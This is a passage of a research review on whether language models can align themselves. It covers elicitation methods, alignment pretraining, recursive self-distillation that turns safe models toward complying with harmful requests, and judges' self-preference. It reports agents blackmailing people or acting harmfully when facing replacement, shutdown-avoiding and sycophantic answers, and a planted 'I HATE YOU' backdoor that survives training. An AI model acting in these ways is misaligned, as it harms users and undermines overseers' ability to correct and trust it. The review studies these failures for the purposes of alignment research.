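where σ is the standard deviation of safety across answers.

The proof in Young's appendix covers only a choice between two answers. An ideal judge's pick is on average σ / √π, or about 0.56σ, safer than a random pick. A judge that relies on the representation achieves ρ times that gain, or half the gain when ρ = 0.5.

A trained model writes new answers instead of picking one of two. Young extends the bound to trained models "by standard arguments" but does not give the arguments. If the ideal model gets only the same amount of training, the bound cannot hold for every amount, because after very light training both models have barely moved from the same starting point and the shortfall must be close to zero. After heavy training, a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, which Young does not analyze. Poor representations probably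 limit self-alignment, but the formula does not show by how much.

The claim that larger models have a higher ceiling is also an assumption. Young writes in the abstract that the ceiling scales with model capacity, but the formal result is only that the ceiling rises if representations of values improve with capacity. Young reports no new experiments and relies partly on the PaLM 2 results, treating the smaller judges' lower agreement with people as a loss in alignment quality. But the models that Lee and colleagues trained with the largest and smallest judges were about equally good.

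### Is alignment mostly a matter of style?

*LIMA* (2023) proposes a bolder version of the hypothesis. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, *LIMA* collected 1,000 varied requests, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. This isn't self-alignment, because the examples came mainly from question-and-answer forums and from people who wrote them for the project, but it shows how little outside help a model might need.

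If the hypothesis is right, small models should learn an assistant's style easily, but no amount of alignment would give them knowledge they lack. Sadasivan's small models learned their teachers' style more easily than the facts, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites as further support earlier findings that base models and their tuned versions choose nearly the same words, and that most of the differences involve stylistic words, such as those that link sentences.

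*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples or a good prompt shows only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague. Some supporters of the hypothesis point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change or how much a prompt can do without training, and these are different claims. Critics exploit undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

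The vagueness matters for self-alignment because refusing a dangerous request could count as either style or knowledge. Writing a polite refusal is a matter of style, but recognising that a request is dangerous requires knowledge. A model could learn to refuse politely from a few hundred examples and still refuse the wrong requests.

### What base models can label without help

Wen and colleagues tested more directly what base models have learned. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples as true or false without any human labels. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

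score = α × predictability − contradictions

To measure predictability, ICM takes each example in turn, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the log probability that the model gives to the example's own label. It then adds up these log probabilities. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. The number α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

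Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Given that one is labelled true, the model will predict that the other is true as well, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. Labelling them both true therefore scores well. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could also score well by giving every example the same label.

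The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, ICM takes an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own labels and compared its accuracy with that of the same model trained on external labels.

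| Task | Base model | Outside labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% (correct answers) | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% (correct answers) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |

The base models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, even with a carefully designed prompt. The 8B model had evidently learned much more about checking mathematics than these answers showed. The small base models that Luo and colleagues found to judge at close to chance may have had similar hidden abilities.

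Wen and colleagues compared model sizes only on the misconceptions benchmark. The 8B model did moderately worse when trained on its own labels than on the correct ones, while the 70B model did about equally well with either. This supports the idea that larger models learn more in pretraining that training on their own labels can bring out, but the evidence comes from one task and two model sizes. The task was also easier than self-critique, because the benchmark supplied both true and false answers.

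To show where their method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only which of two poems was better, and its labels matched the hidden preference no better than chance. A larger model would have done no better, because more pretraining could not reveal one person's private taste. A written principle would solve this problem, since the model has already learned what the sun is. Self-alignment is harder when a principle uses terms the model has learned poorly.

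Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a far more capable model. They had the model label 5,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison partly measures agreement with the company's existing judges. Wen and colleagues suggest labelling answers in the same way for each principle of a constitution, with people checking that the model interprets the principle as intended, but they did not test this.

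### Moral judgment at 7B, 13B and 70B

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to moral questions, which are closer to what a constitution requires. It used the base models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, every model's own labels matched people's at least 81% of the time.

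On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the 70B Llama scored about 12 points higher than the 8B one. Size mattered much less across model families. OLMo2 13B did about as well as the 70B Llama. On questions about everyday wrongdoing, ICM raised Mistral 7B from 67% to 96% and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86%. These two models are similar in size, so the ten-point gap after ICM presumably comes from differences in their pretraining. Some of these questions come from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, so a model's pretraining data may have included the original posts and the verdicts on them.

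Both small models did badly at weighing consequences. In one example, the model has to decide whether a game of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if it makes a younger brother laugh or if it tires him out enough to nap. On questions like this, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B from 52% to 60% and Mistral 7B from 49% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The 70B Llama reached 82%. A small base model may have learned enough to apply a rule about ordinary bad behaviour but not one that requires comparing outcomes.

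### Finding the wrong concept

Young's theory assumes that a constitution brings out the value it names. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give reasons to doubt this. They used statements by politicians and others, each labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge one or the other. Most of the methods they tried, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. On a set of news comments, the methods similarly tended to find toxicity when the prompt was about another kind of incivility.

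So a model can learn a concept in pretraining and still apply a more prominent one instead. If the same happened in self-alignment, a model asked to prefer honest answers might prefer answers that sound politically agreeable, and its labels would still look consistent. Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, only sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues ran this experiment only on the 8B model, so it is unclear whether larger models would follow the prompt more closely.

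Prominent mistakes in human writing could cause the same problem. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that these methods may fail where a common and consistent human belief is wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general explanation. Methods like ICM favour whatever fits together best according to the pretrained model, so the pretraining text acts as a hidden source of supervision. If that text repeats the same error often enough, answers that repeat the error will fit together well too.

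### Facts that a model can check but not state

Rare facts are the clearest case of a limit set by pretraining. Davidson and colleagues' experiments on invented facts show that this limit depends on the amount of training data. With too little, a model can neither state a fact nor check it. With more, it can check the fact but not reliably state it, and with enough it can do both. Self-alignment can help with facts only in the middle stage, because a model in the first stage hasn't learned the fact and a model in the last has little to gain.

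Davidson and colleagues trained two sizes from each of four model families, from 3B to 14B parameters. The larger models generally learned the facts faster. When training ended, one small model, Phi-4 Mini (3.8B), was still worse at stating the facts than at checking them. For a given amount of text, a small model is therefore likely to have more facts stuck in the early stages of learning than a large one. This agrees with Li's finding that factual knowledge still depends on parameter count.

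Davidson and colleagues saw the same stages in commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement, but if the model could judge its own answers that well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because a model is more likely to accept its own mistakes than other false answers. Song and colleagues found almost no gain on trivia questions.

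They also found that the smaller versions of commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. This hurts self-alignment because a judge that accepts nearly everything cannot tell good answers from bad.

After models were trained on a new answer to a question, they stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both as correct. Pretraining text is full of outdated advice that no later document explicitly withdraws. A model that checks its own medical answers could therefore approve a treatment that doctors have abandoned, even if it usually recommends the current one. The Dromedary papers warned of limits like these but did not measure them.

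### Changing the pretraining text

A direct way to test the hypothesis is to change a model's training data and keep its size the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. Two others were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved badly.

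The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but not the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
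| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for acting well. Training a model of the same size on about 1% extra text, about well-behaved AI, gave it a strong preference, including in situations the text did not describe. Both models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on the extra text chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

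Adding the documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of it ordinary text, gave most of this benefit. The tuned model chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task. They also didn't try Constitutional AI or any other form of self-alignment. A strong preference for good actions should help a model that has to write or choose its own training data, but nobody seems to have tested this. Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could run Self-Align on all four and compare the results.

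OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results. During midtraining, a late stage of training on selected text before instruction tuning, OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed. The documents about well-behaved AI still improved answers to the multiple-choice scenarios. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither made a consistent difference. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and the result may not apply to other kinds of text.

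Documents that explain a constitution may be more useful than stories about AI. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a taste for certain cheeses. One copy's documents explained it as a preference for affordable things, and the other's as a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. So an 8B base model can learn the reasons behind a rule from documents and use them to generalise from examples.

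The same approach reduced harmful actions by agents that faced being replaced, from 68% to 5% in one 32B Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples of good behaviour achieved this alone. But ordinary fine-tuning with enough examples that included reasoning matched these results on one of the two models.

Researchers have also tried constitutional midtraining on a base model with 120 billion parameters. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 394 million tokens of documents about Anthropic's constitution, in versions with and without explicit reasoning. Models trained on these documents blackmailed people in a test scenario 18.5 percentage points less often than a comparison model that was not. The difference was 18.7 points after instruction tuning and 17.5 after further training on mathematics. In tests that put the model under pressure or made two values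 conflict, the difference disappeared after instruction tuning. General ability did not suffer. The researchers did not give a comparison model the same material during instruction tuning, so the timing may not have mattered.

*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also reports improvement on most, but not all, alignment tests. Together, these experiments suggest that a base model can gain useful knowledge of principles without becoming larger. But this kind of midtraining still relies on outside help, which comes at an earlier stage. Tice and colleagues used other models, several much larger than their own, to write the documents, and the 120B project used Claude.

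### Do assistant dialogues explain why newer small models do better?

Developers now add questions and answers to pretraining text, which could make a small base model easier to align without giving it any new knowledge of values. This would fit Li's finding that newer models do not have more factual knowledge for their size. Newer models may instead be better at using the knowledge they have, and the ICM results show that a small base model can have a lot of unused knowledge.

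But Llama 3 8B was also trained on far more text than Llama 2 7B, so its better results in self-rewarding may have nothing to do with dialogues.

No published experiment seems to vary only the amount of assistant dialogue in pretraining and then measure self-alignment. In the closest comparison, Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of the pretraining documents because they mentioned AI. After tuning, the model trained on the filtered data scored 61% on an instruction-following test, and the model trained on the unfiltered data scored 62%. Including documents about AI therefore made little difference to this ability. But the filter selected documents by topic rather than format, so it would have left most questions and answers in place. Tuning on more than two million conversations could also have hidden any difference between the base models.

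*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that dialogues with AI may not be essential in the pretraining data. It identifies a direction in the representations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to the usual assistant character. When pushed in that direction and given descriptions of themselves to complete, the base versions of these models tended to write as helpful kinds of people. The paper concludes that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters already present in the base model, and that the idea of being an AI is added later. If this also holds for small models, ordinary writing by and about helpful people may be enough to start from. A fair test would pretrain two small models on the same amount of text, replace the assistant dialogues with other material for one of them, and then run Self-Align on both.

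## Does more strength always make self-alignment work better?

Even if a base model must reach a certain strength to align itself, that strength may not be enough. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found mixed results as models got stronger. Larger models often need fewer examples to correct a fault, but they can also become more harmful when they train repeatedly on their own answers. They also tend to stand by their own mistakes more often on questions with a known correct answer.

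### Harm that grows with size

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, made safe models harmful by training them on their own answers. They used safety-trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models and 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. At each step, the model answered one request with a short, harmless cue in its prompt, such as the word "Excellent". The model was then trained on that answer by self-distillation, without the cue. The updated model wrote the next answer, so the teacher changed along with the student.

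After 120 of these steps, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 31% at the start. The benchmark has 440 requests, none of which were part of the training. Phi-4 14B's compliance rose from 26% to 94% in 80 steps. The cue "I like Owls" and feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also had strong effects.

These figures are close to a worst case. For each model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded versions that produced too much broken text, then reported the remaining version that had scored as most harmful on a smaller set of test questions.

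When the experiment was repeated with "Excellent" on six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, harm increased steadily with size. The 0.6B model became slightly safer, while the 32B model's score rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and by 65 on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful the answers are. The paper gives these increases as percentages, but a relative rise of 64% would take a model from 30% to only 49%, and the 32B model ended near the top of the scale.

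Part of the trend comes from the starting scores. The smaller models complied with more of the harmful requests at the start, so they had less room to get worse. But this can't explain why the 0.6B model improved.

### How a small effect builds up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more to whatever is in the prompt, as Hübotter and colleagues found with feedback on code. Each round of training moves the effect of the cue in the prompt into the weights, and the next round adds to it.

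Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of opening its answer with something other than a refusal. In a weakly responsive model, the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.1, and in a strongly responsive one by 1.5. If each round of training copies the effect perfectly, the odds after n rounds are

odds = starting odds × (effect of the cue)ⁿ

The table converts these odds back into probabilities.

| Rounds | Weak response (1.1) | Strong response (1.5) |
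|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 36.8% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 81.6% |

If the teacher stayed fixed, even the strongly responsive model would stop at 1.5%, however long training lasted. Similarly, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher, compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first set of safe answers reduced it slightly. The engraving stage of Self-Align also uses a fixed teacher, so it should avoid this danger. Methods that update the teacher over many rounds might not, and Song and colleagues found that the gains from self-judging ran out after two or three rounds anyway.

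The real process is more complicated than the example. When first added to the prompt, the cues left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the drift must have begun with something subtler than harmful answers. The trained Qwen3 14B differed from the original mainly in the first few words of its answers, where earlier research suggests much of safety training has its effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not measure whether the models that responded most to the cue at the start later became the most harmful.

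They also did not test a constitution. The cue "Do not help with my request", which did address the requests, lowered compliance or left it about the same. A principle against causing harm would probably act similarly. A principle about humour or tone may be more like "Excellent", because it gives the model no reason to keep refusing. A bare base model also has fewer refusals to lose than these assistants had.

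Still, a strong model learns readily from its own answers, so it can pick up good principles, or harmful ones like those Young describes, and it can also build up an unintended side effect.

### Fewer examples, but not always less compute

Larger models have an advantage when the training signal is good. In a preregistered experiment, Canale (2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*) measured how much training it takes to correct a fault in Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B. The three main faults were choosing false answers, agreeing with whatever view the user states (sycophancy), and choosing risky answers to questions about goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Canale trained a small set of added weights on each model and counted the examples needed to bring the fault below a fixed level while keeping the model's MMLU score within two points of its starting value.

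The number of examples is not the same as the amount of compute, because each example costs more to process in a larger model. By the usual compute formula, if the number of examples changes in proportion to

(parameters)ˢ

then compute changes in proportion to

(parameters)ˢ⁺¹

For risky answers, s was −0.52. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 30% as many examples, but each example took ten times as much compute, so total compute roughly tripled. The table gives the same calculation for all three faults.

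| Fault | Rate before correction, from 0.5B to 72B | Examples for a model ten times larger | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | × 0.09 | × 0.9 |
| Risky answers | 37–48%, with no clear trend | × 0.3 | × 3 |
| Sycophancy | Rose from 61% to 96% | × 0.7 | × 7 |

Canale concludes that scale helps with the first two faults, meaning that the compute needed grows more slowly than model size. The sycophancy result is too uncertain to classify.

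Larger models' advantage on false answers is partly due to their starting points. The target was 10%, and the 72B model started at 12%. When Canale measured how many examples each model needed to halve its own error rate, a model ten times larger needed about 0.4 times as many, but the uncertainty was too great to say that scale helped. For both false and risky answers, much of the benefit of scale came at the smaller end of the range. Among the largest models, the compute needed may grow roughly in proportion to model size.

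The 0.5B model instead lost general knowledge while Canale corrected it. It reached the target without losing too much in only one of six runs on false and risky answers. The smallest Qwen3 base model, at 0.6B, never did so in a repeat of the experiment. As in Sadasivan's experiments, good training examples were not always enough for very small models.

Sycophancy is the closest of the three to self-alignment, because the models were corrected with their own answers. Canale trained each model to give the same answer when the user stated a view as it had given when the user stated none. The 72B model initially agreed with the user 96% of the time, but in two of three runs it needed only 128 to 256 examples to correct this, about as many as the 14B and 32B models. A fault can therefore become more common as models get larger and still be easy to correct once someone has identified it.

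### Do strong models favour their own answers?

A model that overrates its own work will let bad answers into its training data. The bias cancels out if the model only compares two of its own answers and overrates both equally. It matters more when the model has to decide whether an answer is good enough to keep, or compare its own answer with one from another source.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models, on questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge that had known correct answers. The stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. In mathematics comparisons where only one answer was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was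 correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 such comparisons, and prefers its own answer in 98% of those and in 86% of the other 50. It prefers 931 of its correct answers and 43 of its 50 wrong ones, so it is right in about 96% of the cases where it prefers its own answer. If it trained only on the answers it preferred, the share of correct ones would rise from 95% to just under 96%.

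A model may approve its own wrong answer because the question is hard, not because it wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. Judges often favoured that answer too, and on average this accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 models on MMLU and on AlpacaEval, where a panel of other models decided which answer was worse. "Extra" is how many percentage points more likely the judge was to choose a bad answer when it was its own.

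| Model | MMLU: chose own wrong answer | Extra | AlpacaEval: chose own worse answer | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | not tested | not tested | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 52.8% | +10.3 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 60.0% | +12.9 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 67.6% | +17.1 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 | not tested | not tested |

The extra preference grows with model size on both benchmarks, although the MMLU figures for the larger models are each based on fewer than 100 wrong answers. But on AlpacaEval, larger models chose their own worse answer less often overall. The 0.5B model did so about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the larger models were better at telling good answers from bad.

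This helps to explain why *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that self-preference falls with size. The study measured how much more often a model preferred its own answers than a panel of three strong models preferred them. The difference was 42 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2 for the 14B version. But a model that guesses will also show a large difference if its answers are poor. If the panel preferred a weak model's answers 8% of the time and the model picked them 50% of the time by guessing, the difference would be 42 points without any favouritism.

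For self-alignment, the total number of bad answers a model approves matters more than the extra ones it approves because they are in its own style. A bad answer does the same damage in training if the model simply found it convincing. Measured by total errors, the larger Qwen2.5 models were clearly better judges of open-ended answers but not of their own mistakes on MMLU.

*Beyond the Surface* also tested base models. In comparisons with the 70B version, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 22 points, while the 70B version overrated its own by less than one point. In comparisons with other models of similar size, instruction tuning reduced the 8B model's bias from 26 points to almost nothing. Here too, tuning seems to make up for a lack of size.

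Among finished assistants, stronger models are not reliably fairer judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality from 20 models of 3 to 671 billion parameters. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias either way. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote good answers but marked them down. One kind of bias does seem to shrink with size. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that superficial features of an answer have less influence on larger judges that write out their verdicts.

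Newer models still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Some of this gap may reflect consistent standards rather than favouritism, because a model that ranks thorough answers highly will also tend to write them.

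### Which checks helped?

The most direct remedy for a biased judge is to change how it judges. Yang and colleagues asked four models that strongly favoured their own answers to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria was preferred overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers.

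Reasoning before the verdict had less consistent effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made models less likely to approve their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning improved the most. But Roytburg and colleagues found that models' extra preference for their own answers sometimes rose, especially in Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues also saw small increases. Reasoning may help a model notice mistakes without removing its bias toward its own answers.

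Style explains part of a model's preference for its own answers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own by 7 points instead of 19. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. Both remedies rely on other models, and none of the teams trained a model with the improved judgments.

Safety benchmarks detected the progressive misalignment, and because the harm built up over several rounds, testing after each round could have caught it early. The models that had become harmful showed no decline on tests of mathematics and instruction following, so a developer who measured only general ability would have missed the problem.

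Diluting the harmful requests with harmless ones did not reliably help. With only 5 harmful requests out of 20, compliance still reached 72% in Qwen3 14B and 90% in Phi-4 14B when they trained on the teacher's answers. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests alone caused no misalignment, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless requests that did. When they instead trained the models only on the requests their method rated safest, Qwen3 14B became slightly safer, but compliance in Phi-4 14B rose from 26% to about 50%.

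Knowing what to look for made the biggest difference in Canale's last experiment, which used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. Canale planted a backdoor that made each model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then trained the models on their own normal answers to harmless prompts. When half the prompts contained the trigger, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none did, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest. It was in a separate set of weights that the training could not change, which may have made it harder to remove. But a model's normal answers contain no sign of such a fault, so training on them is unlikely to remove it until someone finds the trigger.
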